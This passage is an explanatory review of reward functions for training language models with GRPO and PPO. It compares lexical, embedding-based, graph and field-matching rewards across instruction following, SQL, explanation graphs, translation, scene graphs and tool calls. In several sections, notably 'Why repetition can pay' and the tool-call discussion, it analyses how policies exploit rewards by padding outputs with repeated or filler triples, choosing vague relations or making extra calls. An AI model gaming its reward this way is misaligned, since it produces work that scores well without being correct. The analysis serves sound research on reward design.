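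BLEU scores can also reflect format. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the user asked for a JSON object with two named keys. The JSON answer scored 8.7 and an answer in ordinary prose scored 2.7, although both reached the same verdict. On mathematics and reasoning, however, BLEU scores agreed poorly with human judgments. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because people write equivalent expressions in different ways. For example, an answer of 0.5 has no words in common with a reference of 1/2.

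### What happened in training

For the main training runs, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, most of them related to writing, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference. They trained three models with GRPO on BLEU and, for comparison, with the 8B reward model, with random rewards and with supervised fine-tuning on the same references. These are the average scores on four tests of instruction following, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

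| Training | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

On the larger Qwen model, BLEU improved results by 10.3 points and the reward model by 11.6. The reward model's lead was wider on the smaller Qwen model, but BLEU came out slightly ahead on Llama, whose baseline had already gone through supervised training on the full 50,000 prompts. The random rewards rule out the possibility that GRPO would have helped regardless of the reward.

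The last row weakens the case for BLEU. Supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and roughly tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues caution that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, since the supervised runs went over the same data about nine times. Still, a developer with good references can also just train on them. BLEU has a clearer advantage over the reward model, because its fastest implementation scored an answer about 48 times as quickly.

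The results also depended on the prompts and the references. In smaller runs on the 7B Qwen model with 1,000 prompts each, training on the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, random prompts 40.7 and the easiest 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. On the hard prompts, references from Claude gave an average of 42.4, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly rated model, gave 34.6, almost no improvement. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and the training runs capped answers at 512, so the brevity penalty may have lowered the reward for answers regardless of their quality. Using five references together gave 44.2, no better than the single references that came with the data, about half of which were written by people.

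Two annotators then compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the 7B Qwen model on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These results support at most rough parity, because the measure counts ties in BLEU's favour and both annotators were co-authors of the paper. An automatic check of factual claims against web searches gave the BLEU-trained model a small lead on two of three question sets and a near tie on the third.

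These results only partly apply to structured outputs. The answers were mostly free text, often hundreds of words long. At that length, a good answer and a good reference tend to share names, numbers and phrases that the task requires, and a few synonyms hardly reduce the overlap. A triple has three words, and a single word can determine whether it is true.

### String matching for SQL

Stoisser and colleagues tested a lexical reward on SQL. They trained a 7B Qwen model and a compressed 8B LLaMA model, first with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and then with GRPO on BIRD, a demanding set of database questions. They tried four rewards: string matching, a comparison of query parts such as `SELECT` and `WHERE`, and two scores from the model o3-mini. One of the o3-mini scores is called "execution-based", but it doesn't involve running the query. Instead, o3-mini estimates how many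 changes the query needs, and the reward for x changes is 1/(x + 1).

String matching was the best single reward. The accuracies on BIRD, in percent, were nevertheless low:

| Training | LLaMA 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| Supervised, with worked reasoning | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Then GRPO, string matching alone | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Then GRPO, string matching and a model judge | 8.6 | 10.8 |
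| Then GRPO, all four rewards | 8.0 | 15.5 |

String matching nearly doubled LLaMA's accuracy, but Qwen ended slightly below its accuracy before GRPO and further below that of the untrained model. On a separate test of questions about tables, where the models answer directly instead of writing SQL, string matching raised LLaMA from 43.7% to 51.7% and Qwen from 45.2% to 54.3%. Stoisser and colleagues don't give the scores for the other single rewards, so how far string matching led is unknown. They also lacked full access to the databases and had o3-mini judge whether each query was correct. OpenAI's o1 scored only 25.4% on BIRD under the same judge.

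Stoisser and colleagues attribute the early benefit to the score being continuous. Suppose LLaMA had a 4.7% chance of success on every question. With eight attempts per question, an all-or-nothing reward would be zero for the whole group 68% of the time. String matching would still score a query that names the right table higher than one that doesn't. They add that relying on string matching alone can reduce performance later in training. That fits the café queries, where the policy already has the right table, column and vendor. It only has to choose between `SUM` and `MAX`, and that choice affects the score less than a harmless short name does.

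### When to use a lexical reward

Lexical rewards work best when outputs are long, the references are good and of similar length, and the task determines much of the wording. A free-text field inside a record, such as a summary of a complaint, may meet these conditions. Even there, a learned scorer may do better. In *LexReward* (2026), a ROUGE reward improved the style of a legal model's writing, but less than a trained reward model did. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, human evaluators preferred answers from models trained with a small learned scorer to answers from models trained with traditional metrics. *BLEUBERI*, however, found near parity between lexical and learned rewards. Differences in references and prompts could explain much of this discrepancy.

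Developers may also need to block shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses a reward based on SARI, a word-overlap score that compares a simplified sentence with both the original and a reference. The reward includes a penalty for copying the original and a length penalty meant to keep the model from learning to write too much.

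For short records, triples and queries, a lexical reward is most useful as temporary partial credit while the policy rarely gets an output completely right. It becomes risky once most outputs share most of their words with the reference, because the remaining errors are often a single wrong digit, a swapped argument or the wrong function. A high score then mainly shows that the policy has learned the template.

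## Rewarding similarity of meaning and graph distance

Word overlap gives the paraphrase (cigarettes; causes; tumours) little credit because it shares only one word with the reference (smoking; causes; cancer). A semantic similarity reward instead compares embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes for a word or a longer text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the benefit with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second is a paraphrase. However, a semantic similarity reward can also give a false statement a high score if its meaning is closely related to that of a true one.

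### Matching tokens by meaning

BERTScore compares an output with a reference in four steps:

1. A network such as BERT reads each text and computes a vector for every token. The vector depends on the surrounding words as well as the token itself.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between every output token and every reference token. This is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.
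3. It finds the best match for each reference token and averages these similarities to get recall. It does the same for each output token to get precision.
4. It combines the two into an F1 score.

If x is the reference, y is the output and all vectors have length one, then

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, x_i \cdot y_j$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between "smoking" and "cigarettes", 0.8 between "cancer" and "tumours", and 1 between the two uses of "causes". Paraphrase B then scores 0.87, compared with 0.33 for single-word overlap.

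The reversed triple A contains exactly the reference's words, so it would score 1 if the vectors ignored context. Because the vectors depend on context, A scores somewhat less, by an amount that depends on the network. The repeated triple C also scores close to 1, because BERTScore, unlike BLEU, doesn't clip repeated matches. Both copies of "smoking" can match the same reference token.

Zhang and colleagues tested sensitivity to word order on sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each metric scored a random pair of paraphrases above a random pair with different meanings, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore reached 0.685, compared with 0.527 for BLEU and 0.536 for ROUGE-L. On ordinary pairs of questions, BERTScore reached 0.761, BLEU 0.707 and ROUGE-L 0.740. BERTScore therefore detects swapped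 words better than the two word-overlap metrics, but it still ranked a pair with different meanings above a paraphrase about 31% of the time.

Triples A and B are probably a harder case than the word-swapping test, where true paraphrases also shared most of their words. A shares all three words with its reference, while B shares only one. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary question pairs scored 0.351 on swapped pairs, worse than chance, but one also trained on swapped pairs scored 0.831. A developer who expects reversed relations could therefore train the scorer on examples of them.

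On ordinary text, BERTScore correlates with human ratings better than BLEU does. Agreement on single sentences matters most for a reward. For single sentences translated from German to English, BERTScore's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.550, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.264 and 0.178.

Optional weighting by inverse document frequency could help with structured outputs. It gives a token less weight the more references contain it, and almost none if all of them do. Field names such as `vendor` would then contribute little to a receipt's score. In the original tests, this weighting helped with image captions but made little difference for translation.

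Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, which subtracts b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divides by 1 − b. Rescaling does not change the ranking of outputs. It does not change GRPO's advantages either, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. But the scale matters in a method that subtracts a KL penalty directly from the reward. If b were 0.8, rescaling would multiply every difference in reward by five, which has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as dividing beta by five.

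### Comparing whole graphs

Graph-BERTScore treats each triple as a sentence and computes BERTScore for every pairing of an output triple with a reference triple. It then finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, S. If the output has n triples and the reference has m, precision is S/n and recall is S/m, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2S}{n+m}$$

The one-to-one rule penalizes repetition. For C, S is 1, n is 2 and m is 1, so the score is 0.67. But the score for a single triple is still its BERTScore, so the reversal problem remains. If A scored 0.95 and B 0.87, their advantages in a GRPO group with C would be 1.02 and 0.34, while C's would be −1.36. The update would reinforce A most, although it is the only false output, and discourage C, which is true but repetitive.

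Graph edit distance is the minimum number of node and edge additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output's graph into the reference graph, so it requires no embeddings. It is usually divided by an upper bound so that it lies between 0 and 1. Since a lower distance is better, a reward might be one minus the normalized distance.

A and B are both two edits from the reference. A needs its edge deleted and a new one added in the opposite direction, while B needs two nodes relabeled. The distance therefore penalizes A's reversed edge, but it penalizes B's two harmless synonyms just as much. C needs no edits if the program stores only distinct triples, and one deletion if it keeps duplicates.

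Matching can become slow for large graphs. *SCRIBES* (2025), which concerns extracting triples from web pages, uses a shortcut during training. It scores all pairs of reference and output triples, then repeatedly accepts the best remaining pair that doesn't conflict with an earlier choice. This can miss the best assignment. Suppose one output triple has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two reference triples, and another has 0.8 and 0.1. The shortcut accepts the 0.9 pair first, which leaves the second triple with 0.1 and gives a total of 1.0, although the other assignment gives 1.6. If scoring takes more than 60 seconds, the program extrapolates from the matches found so far. The resulting fuzzy score stands in for one based on a language model's judgements, which would take too many resources to compute at every step.

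### The explanation-graph experiment

Han and colleagues compared these measures directly as rewards. They used two datasets in which a model answers a question and explains its answer as a set of triples:

- **ExplaGraph** gives a belief and an argument, and the model decides whether the argument supports or counters the belief. The explanation must be a connected graph without cycles that links concepts from both. There are 2,368 training examples and 398 development examples.
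- **COPA-SSE** gives a premise and two options, and the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect. Crowd workers wrote the explanations, which don't have to form a connected graph. The dataset has 1,000 training examples and 500 test examples, and the highest-rated explanation serves as the reference.

They first fine-tuned FLAN-T5 models of three sizes on the references, then trained them with PPO. The reward came from either a reward model or one of four candidate metrics: Graph-BLEU, Graph-ROUGE, Graph-BERTScore and graph edit distance.

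The table gives semantic correctness on ExplaGraph for the 11B model, in percent. This automatic measure requires every triple to make sense and the graph to imply the right stance.

| Metric used as reward | Metric alone | Metric plus reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.18 (before reinforcement learning) | 44.47 (reward model alone) |
| Graph-ROUGE | 26.38 | 44.47 |
| Graph-BLEU | 36.93 | 44.22 |
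| Graph edit distance | 40.95 | 45.47 |
| Graph-BERTScore | 46.73 | 48.49 |

Graph-BERTScore was the best metric in both columns. Graph-BLEU barely improved the model, and Graph-ROUGE made it worse. Neither helped when added to the reward model. Han and colleagues suggest that n-gram counts mean less when the text consists of separate triples.

For the smaller models, the metric did much less:

| Reward | 780M | 3B | 11B |
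|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 13.07 | 27.63 | 35.18 |
| Reward model | 13.07 | 36.18 | 44.47 |
| Graph-BERTScore | 13.57 | 28.73 | 46.73 |
| Sum of both | 16.33 | 36.38 | 48.49 |

The 3B model gained 8.6 points from the reward model but only 1.1 from Graph-BERTScore. On COPA-SSE, where the paper reports reinforcement learning results only for the 11B model, training with the reward model gave better results on every measure of the explanation, including Graph-BERTScore (67.93, compared with 67.50 for the model trained on that metric). Graph-BERTScore led the reward model by more than a point only for the 11B model on ExplaGraph, and its 0.5-point lead for the 780M model is a difference of two graphs.

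### Testing the interpretation

Han and colleagues describe their method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but according to a footnote they used no human preferences. To train the reward model, they paired samples from the fine-tuned policy with the references and always labelled the reference as better, so a correct explanation in different words counts as worse. Both rewards therefore come from the same references, although the metric compares an output with one particular reference, while the reward model learns what references look like in general.

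Human evaluation casts some doubt on those labels. Two assessors ranked three graphs for each of 100 ExplaGraph examples without knowing their sources. The average ranks, where lower is better, were 1.94 for the reference, 1.98 for the model after reinforcement learning and 2.08 for the supervised model. Random ranking would give each about 2.00. The reference came last in 75 of the 200 rankings, more often than either model's graph. The assessors also agreed little with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18, where zero is chance level. The evaluation is consistent with a small improvement from reinforcement learning, but it can't confirm the large gains in the automatic scores.

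Graph-BERTScore served as both a reward and an evaluation metric, so a rise in that score shows only that the training worked as intended. The other measures are more informative. On ExplaGraph with the 11B model, the Graph-BERTScore reward also gave the best structural correctness, semantic correctness and edge accuracy of the four reward metrics. The average edit distance with this reward was 0.57, slightly better than the 0.59 of the model trained to reduce edit distance.

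The size of the differences is less certain. The test labels weren't public, so Han and colleagues reported results on the same development set they used to compare settings. With the 11B model, Graph-BERTScore led the reward model by 2.26 points, or nine of the set's 398 graphs. Chance variation between examples could produce a gap of that size. Graph-BERTScore led edit distance by 23 graphs and Graph-BLEU by 39, so its advantage over word overlap is the best supported.

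The paper also reports that adding the two rewards worked better than taking a weighted average:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{model}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{metric}}$$

With α at 0.5, the average is half the sum. Training then maximizes ½R − β·KL, where R is now the plain sum. That expression equals ½(R − 2β·KL), so halving the reward has the same effect on the balance as doubling beta, unless the training software rescales rewards. The paper's appendix contains the results needed to check this for ExplaGraph:

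| Setting (11B model) | Structural correctness | Semantic correctness | Graph-BERTScore | Edge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, beta 0.3 | 61.81 | 48.49 | 47.50 | 44.16 |
| Sum, beta 0.6 | 52.23 | 37.77 | 42.10 | 34.45 |
| Average, beta 0.3 | 51.76 | 41.21 | 40.59 | 35.53 |

The average at beta 0.3 gave results much closer to the sum at beta 0.6 than to the sum at beta 0.3. So most of the average's apparent disadvantage probably came from a stronger KL penalty, which fits the guess in the paper that the weights had weakened the rewards.

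The same reasoning applies to the benefit of combining rewards. Adding a second reward increases the total and so weakens the penalty, even if the second reward brings no new information. When the weights summed to one, no mixture exceeded 42.46% semantic correctness, which is lower than either reward achieved alone. A mixture with 90% of its weight on Graph-BERTScore reached 39.45%, compared with 46.73% for Graph-BERTScore alone. Such a large drop from a small change in weights suggests that results vary by several points between runs. A fairer test would have compared the sum with each single reward at several values of beta.

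### Why repetition can pay

At a beta of 0.1, the reward kept rising as the policy moved far from its starting point, but semantic correctness was only 38.44%. The model had begun to write longer graphs with unnecessary triples. For one example about banning cosmetic surgery, the reference has five triples and the model trained at beta 0.3 wrote three. The model trained at beta 0.1 wrote eight, including two exact repeats and two that made cosmetic surgery and plastic surgery synonyms of each other.

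Graph-BERTScore's one-to-one rule should discourage a model from repeating triples, but only partly. Suppose an output has three triples that each match a different one of five reference triples with a similarity of 0.9. The total is 2.7, so the F1 score is 2 × 2.7 / 8, or 0.675. If the model adds two repeats, the assignment can pair them with the two remaining reference triples. Suppose these pairs each have a similarity of 0.6 because all the triples concern the same topic. The total then rises to 3.9 and the F1 score to 2 × 3.9 / 10, or 0.78.

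In general, an extra triple that pairs with an unused reference triple raises the score if its similarity is more than half the current F1 score. Raw BERTScore easily exceeds this threshold because even unrelated sentences score well above zero. Rescaling it would lower the credit for filler triples. Once the output has as many triples as the reference, an extra one can help only by improving the assignment, and an exact repeat usually lowers precision. The runs at beta 0.1 also used the reward model, which may have encouraged the excess.

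Han and colleagues found milder repetition at beta 0.3, including a triple that listed entrapment as a synonym of entrapment. But the average number of triples barely changed, from 3.0 before reinforcement learning to 3.1 after.

### Lexical, semantic and mixed rewards for translation

Translation allows a cleaner comparison of word overlap and meaning as rewards. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with a lexical reward (BLEU), a semantic reward (COMETKiwi) and the sum of the two. COMETKiwi belongs to the COMET family of neural networks, which are trained to predict human ratings of translations.

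The standard COMET model takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *SSR-Zero*. COMETKiwi doesn't use a reference, so it can score a good translation highly even if the reference uses different words, and it can provide rewards for sentences that have no reference. But it was trained on ratings of translations, so its scores may not carry over to triples or JSON records.

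The training set had 13,130 examples in English and Chinese. Training used GRPO with eight sampled outputs per prompt and no KL penalty. A response in the wrong format received −3, and any other response received 1 plus its translation score. For evaluation, the team added XCOMET, another learned metric, which uses a reference and was not part of the reward. The table gives results for the 7B model, with translation into Chinese first and into English second.

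| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 31.14 / 18.23 | 63.38 / 68.27 | 69.83 / 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 / 23.56 | 64.57 / 65.35 | 70.21 / 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 / 16.62 | 72.07 / 71.66 | 79.37 / 86.07 |
| Sum of both | 40.97 / 23.98 | 69.43 / 70.81 | 76.36 / 86.17 |

Training on each metric raised that metric and often lowered the other. Training on BLEU made translations more literal and, for translation into English, lowered both learned scores below the baseline. Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU in both directions but raised XCOMET, which suggests that the gain wasn't specific to COMETKiwi. However, XCOMET is closely related to COMETKiwi, so the two may share weaknesses.

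The mixed reward kept most of both gains. It gave slightly higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone, for both the 7B and 3B models and in both directions, possibly because poor translations can have nearly the same BLEU score but different COMETKiwi scores.

The semantic reward also transferred better to language pairs absent from training. On three such pairs, the 7B model averaged 82.43 on XCOMET when trained with COMETKiwi as the reward and 76.59 when trained with BLEU. A standard instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size averaged 78.54. On the training languages, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data by about 1.4 XCOMET points into English and 2.1 into Chinese. Chang and colleagues had found no such advantage over supervised fine-tuning when they used BLEU to train models on general instructions.

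### Exact and soft matching of scene graphs

Experiments on scene graphs bring the question back to structured outputs. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, each with a label and a bounding box, and the relations between them, such as (person; riding; horse). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model with GRPO on three rewards for recall:

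- The hard reward counts a triple only if all three labels match the reference exactly and both boxes overlap the correct ones well enough.
- The relaxed reward keeps the box requirement but uses embedding similarity in place of exact labels.
- The soft reward pairs each output object with a reference object, based on label similarity and box position. It then multiplies the similarities of the subject, relation and object.

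The evaluation measured recall, which is the share of reference triples the models found, and mean recall, which averages recall over relation types so that rare relations count as much as common ones.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Mean recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 23.75 | 11.43 |
| Relaxed | 24.05 | 9.61 |
| Soft | 21.92 | 5.61 |

The soft reward gave the most partial credit and the worst results, especially for rare relations. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the evaluation metric matters more than giving a smooth signal. The evaluation requires exact labels, so it favours the hard reward, just as a Graph-BERTScore evaluation favours a Graph-BERTScore reward.

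The fall in mean recall may also reflect a preference for vague relations. Suppose a model gives "riding" a probability of 0.4, and "on" and "sitting on" 0.3 each. An exact reward favours "riding". Now suppose the similarity is 0.6 between "on" and "riding", 0.9 between "on" and "sitting on", and 0.5 between "riding" and "sitting on". The expected soft reward is 0.81 for "on", 0.77 for "sitting on" and 0.73 for "riding", so the policy does best by choosing "on", a common word close in meaning to both alternatives.

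Feng, Yin and colleagues (*SGG-R³*, 2026) found a way to make soft matching help. Their reward compares triples using Sentence-BERT, a network that computes one vector for a whole sentence. It multiplies the similarity of the triples by the similarity of their relations and gives rarer relations more weight. A second part of the reward groups the reference triples into clusters of similar meaning and rewards outputs that are close to these clusters.

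With the same starting model, this gave higher recall on the PSG dataset than a standard recall reward (52.49% against 50.40%) and higher mean recall (44.30% against 42.26%). On VG150, the dataset Chen and colleagues used for their comparison, mean recall rose from 13.94% to 14.78%. The weighting counters the drift towards common relations, but the experiment tested all the changes together, so the contribution of similarity alone is unknown.

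These recall figures don't penalize extra triples. As written, the cluster reward in *SGG-R³* even grows without a cap as the output adds triples in the covered clusters. The soft reward of Chen and colleagues adds up credit over all output triples and divides by the number of reference triples, so C would earn twice as much as a single correct triple unless the program first removed duplicates.

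*SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) measures the effect of ignoring precision. On PSG, the model of Chen and colleagues found 36.4% of the reference relations, but only 10.5% of the relations it listed were correct. A much smaller model, trained with exact matching, rewards for precision and F1, and penalties for unsupported objects and relations, found 21.7% of the reference relations, and 33.8% of those it listed were correct. The two systems differ in other ways, but reinforcement learning with this reward also raised the smaller model's precision from 27.2% to 33.8% and its recall from 19.4% to 21.7%.

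Makarov and colleagues used soft matching only for evaluation. Their program first pairs objects by the position of their boxes and accepts identical labels. It then uses a language model to judge whether differing labels, such as "person" and "man", mean the same thing in context. Soft matching raised the object F1 score of Chen and colleagues' model from 0.410 to 0.592, but raised the score of Makarov and colleagues' own model only from 0.630 to 0.640. Exact matching had therefore understated how well Chen and colleagues' model recognized objects. That model's relation precision rose only from 10.5% to 11.7%, so synonyms explain few of its excess relations.

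When the list of relations is open, an exact comparison can't credit a suitable relation that the annotators never used, so soft matching is harder to avoid. *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (2026) uses a frozen embedding model to compute its reward in this setting, and withholds that reward if any required part of the response is missing. *Kongzi* (2025), a model for historical texts, converts each whole knowledge graph to one vector and rewards the cosine similarity between the output's vector and the reference's. A single vector makes it difficult to tell which fact is wrong, and one reversed edge in a large graph may hardly change the vector.

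Comparing triples in the right order can solve much of the reversal problem. The soft reward of Chen and colleagues first matches objects, then looks for a relation between them in the same direction. In the health example, it would match "smoking" with "smoking" and "cancer" with "cancer", find no reference edge from cancer to smoking, and give A's relation zero. B would score 0.8 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.64. This reward uses the same kind of embeddings as before, but only to check whether two labels mean the same thing, while an exact rule checks the direction.

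## Matching the output to a reference part by part

An exact rule can check the direction of a triple only if the program knows which word is the head and which is the tail. A field-matching reward uses this kind of knowledge throughout. It compares parts that have the same role, such as one record's total with another's, in four steps:

1. Parse the output and the reference into parts. A part may be a field with its value, a triple, a tool call or an event.
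2. Pair each output part with at most one reference part, choosing the pairs with the highest total score.
3. Score each pair. An exact comparison gives 1 or 0, and a graded one can give partial credit.
4. Combine the scores, with a penalty for reference parts that the output lacks and for output parts that the reference lacks.

JSON fields are easy to pair by name. Pairing the items in a list of triples, calls or events takes a search, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one assignment. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, use it to score tool calls over many turns. They warn that without such an assignment, a policy could earn credit by repeating similar calls.

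### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the output has n parts, the reference has m, and k pairs match exactly. With whole parts in place of words, precision, recall and F1 become:

$$P = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+m}$$

For example, the reference for a receipt might have three fields: vendor, date and total. The model gets the vendor and date right, gives the total as 49.80 instead of 4.98, and invents a tip. Two of its four fields match the reference, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Removing the tip would raise F1 to 0.67, and correcting the total instead would raise it to 0.86.

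Recall alone, which *SO-Bench* used in its reward, doesn't penalise the invented tip. Precision alone gives full marks to a record that contains only the vendor's name. F1 penalises both invented and missing fields. It needs an extra rule for inputs with nothing to extract, because an empty output then scores zero divided by zero, and developers normally want it to score 1.

With exact matching of whole triples, the reversed triple A and the paraphrase B both score 0. The repeated triple C has one match among two output triples, so its F1 is 2/3, or 1 if the program removes duplicates first. With duplicates kept, a GRPO group of A, B, C and an exact copy of the reference has advantages of −0.96, −0.96, 0.58 and 1.35. Training no longer favors the false triple A, but it discourages the true paraphrase B just as strongly as A. Scoring the head, relation and tail separately still gives A and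 B the same score, because each matches the reference only on "causes".

### Partial credit for tool calls

Tool calls have more internal structure, so there are more ways to be partly right. The reward that Qian and colleagues designed for *ToolRL* has three components. Let N be the set of tool names in the reference and N̂ the set in the output. For each reference call j, let K be its set of parameter names and K̂ the set in the call paired with it:

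$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N \cap \hat N|}{|N \cup \hat N|}, \qquad r_{\text{param}} = \sum_j \frac{|K_j \cap \hat K_j|}{|K_j \cup \hat K_j|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_j (\text{number of correct values in call } j)$$

The program chooses the pairing with the highest sum and divides that sum by the maximum possible. The maximum is one point for the names, one for each reference call and one for each reference parameter. It then stretches the result to a scale from −3 to 3:

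$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{\text{maximum}} - 3$$

Suppose the reference is `get_weather(city=Paris, unit=C)` and the model writes `search_web(city=Paris, unit=C)`. The model gets 0 points for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values. The call to the wrong tool therefore scores 3 points out of 4, or 1.5 on the final scale.

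The formula can also fail to penalize arguments swapped between tools. Suppose the reference has calls for the weather in Paris and the time in Rome, but the model's output has calls for the weather in Rome and the time in Paris. The set of tool names is correct, and because the pairing ignores tool names, the program can pair the calls by city and give the output full marks.

These results follow from the published formula. The software may be stricter, because *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which adopts the same definitions, says that parameter names earn credit only when the tool name is right.

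### Gating on the tool name

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, make that condition explicit. A call to the wrong tool scores 0. The right tool earns 0.4, exactly the right set of parameter names adds 0.3, and a fully correct set of values adds another 0.3. The reward is the average over the reference calls, with a small additional term for format. Applied to the weather request, the correctness scores are:

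| Output | ToolRL (−3 to 3) | MATCH (0 to 1) | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather(city=Paris, unit=C)` | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| `search_web(city=Paris, unit=C)` | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| `get_weather(city=London, unit=C)` | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| `get_weather(city=Paris)` | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The correct call, made twice | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If a GRPO group contains only the three faulty single calls, ToolRL's reward gives the call to the wrong tool an advantage of 0.71 and the weather call without a unit an advantage of −1.41. The gated reward gives them advantages of −1.28 and 0.12, respectively. An all-or-nothing reward gives all three calls an advantage of zero.

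Liu and colleagues compared the three kinds of reward on a 7B Qwen model, using the same 4,000 training examples as Qian and colleagues. They trained once on all the data and once with a curriculum, which selects prompts near the model's current level and adds some harder ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on API-Bank, a test of tool use in dialogues, and on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

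| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all data | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL's additive reward | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| Gated reward | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

The gated reward did best in every column. The untrained model already scored 62.48% on API-Bank. Training on all the data with the additive reward raised that score by less than two points, and training with the all-or-nothing reward lowered it. The percentages are consistent with a test of 597 questions, which would mean the gated reward led the additive one by 14 questions, a gap that could be due to chance. The lead is wider with the curriculum, where the reward also helps determine which prompts the policy sees.

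The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gating, because MATCH also makes parameter names and values all-or-nothing within each call. The all-or-nothing scores on BFCL with all data are also identical, in every category, to those Feng and colleagues had published for an earlier model, Tool-N1, so they may come from that work rather than a new run under the same conditions.

In further tests on API-Bank, all with the curriculum, rewarding only the tool name gave 64.15%, about the same as the all-or-nothing reward. Also rewarding the parameter names raised this to 69.51%, and adding the values raised it to 72.19%, with the last gain coming entirely from the hardest level. The exact weights mattered less, since seven different settings gave between 69.32% and 72.50%.

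MATCH doesn't penalise extra calls. Instead of choosing between three tools, a policy can call all of them and still get full credit for the right one. Extra calls may be harmless when looking up the weather, but not when making a payment. ToolRL's formula penalises calling an additional tool, because that enlarges the set of tool names, but it doesn't penalise repeating the same call.

Qu and colleagues' reward includes an adjustable penalty for each unmatched call. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved precision but slightly lowered recall, probably because the policy also stopped making some useful calls. They kept the penalty at 0 in their main runs, but a needless call in the same turn as others still lowers the score because the reward for a turn is the average over its calls.

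### How fine the credit should be

Qian and colleagues tested coarser versions of their own reward. The second version requires an exact set of tool names and exact sets of parameter names. The third requires all the arguments of a call to be right, and the last requires everything to be right. These are the overall accuracies on BFCL, in percent:

| Credit | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
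| Graded throughout | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Exact names, separate values | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| Exact arguments | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| All or nothing | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

Finer credit did better than all-or-nothing credit on all three models, though by under two points on Qwen 3B. All-or-nothing credit hurt the other two models in different ways. Llama's accuracy on the benchmark's curated calls fell from 74.38% to 52.00%. Qwen 1.5B wrote those calls almost as well as before (76.44%, compared with 77.96%). Its loss came largely from requests that no available tool could serve, where its accuracy fell from 56.44% to 12.24%.

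When the correctness reward ranged from −1 to 1 instead of −3 to 3, making its weight closer to that of the format reward (0 or 1), overall accuracy fell to 39.47% on Qwen 1.5B, 51.76% on Qwen 3B and 42.47% on Llama. On the smallest model, the drop again came mainly from requests without a suitable tool, where accuracy fell to 16.44%, while accuracy on curated calls rose slightly.

An effect this large is surprising given how GRPO computes advantages. If every output in a group has the right format, tripling the correctness scores leaves the advantages unchanged, just as rescaling BERTScore does. Qian and colleagues use no KL penalty, so nothing else depends on the scale. The change can therefore affect only groups in which some outputs break the format, and these are common mainly in the first 30 or so steps. Either those steps have lasting effects, or accuracy on this category varies a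 lot between runs.

Shifting the weight gradually from format to correctness gave 45.71%, 53.81% and 46.85%. Switching abruptly after 30 steps gave 38.85%, 50.66% and 41.33%, worse than the fixed scale on every model.

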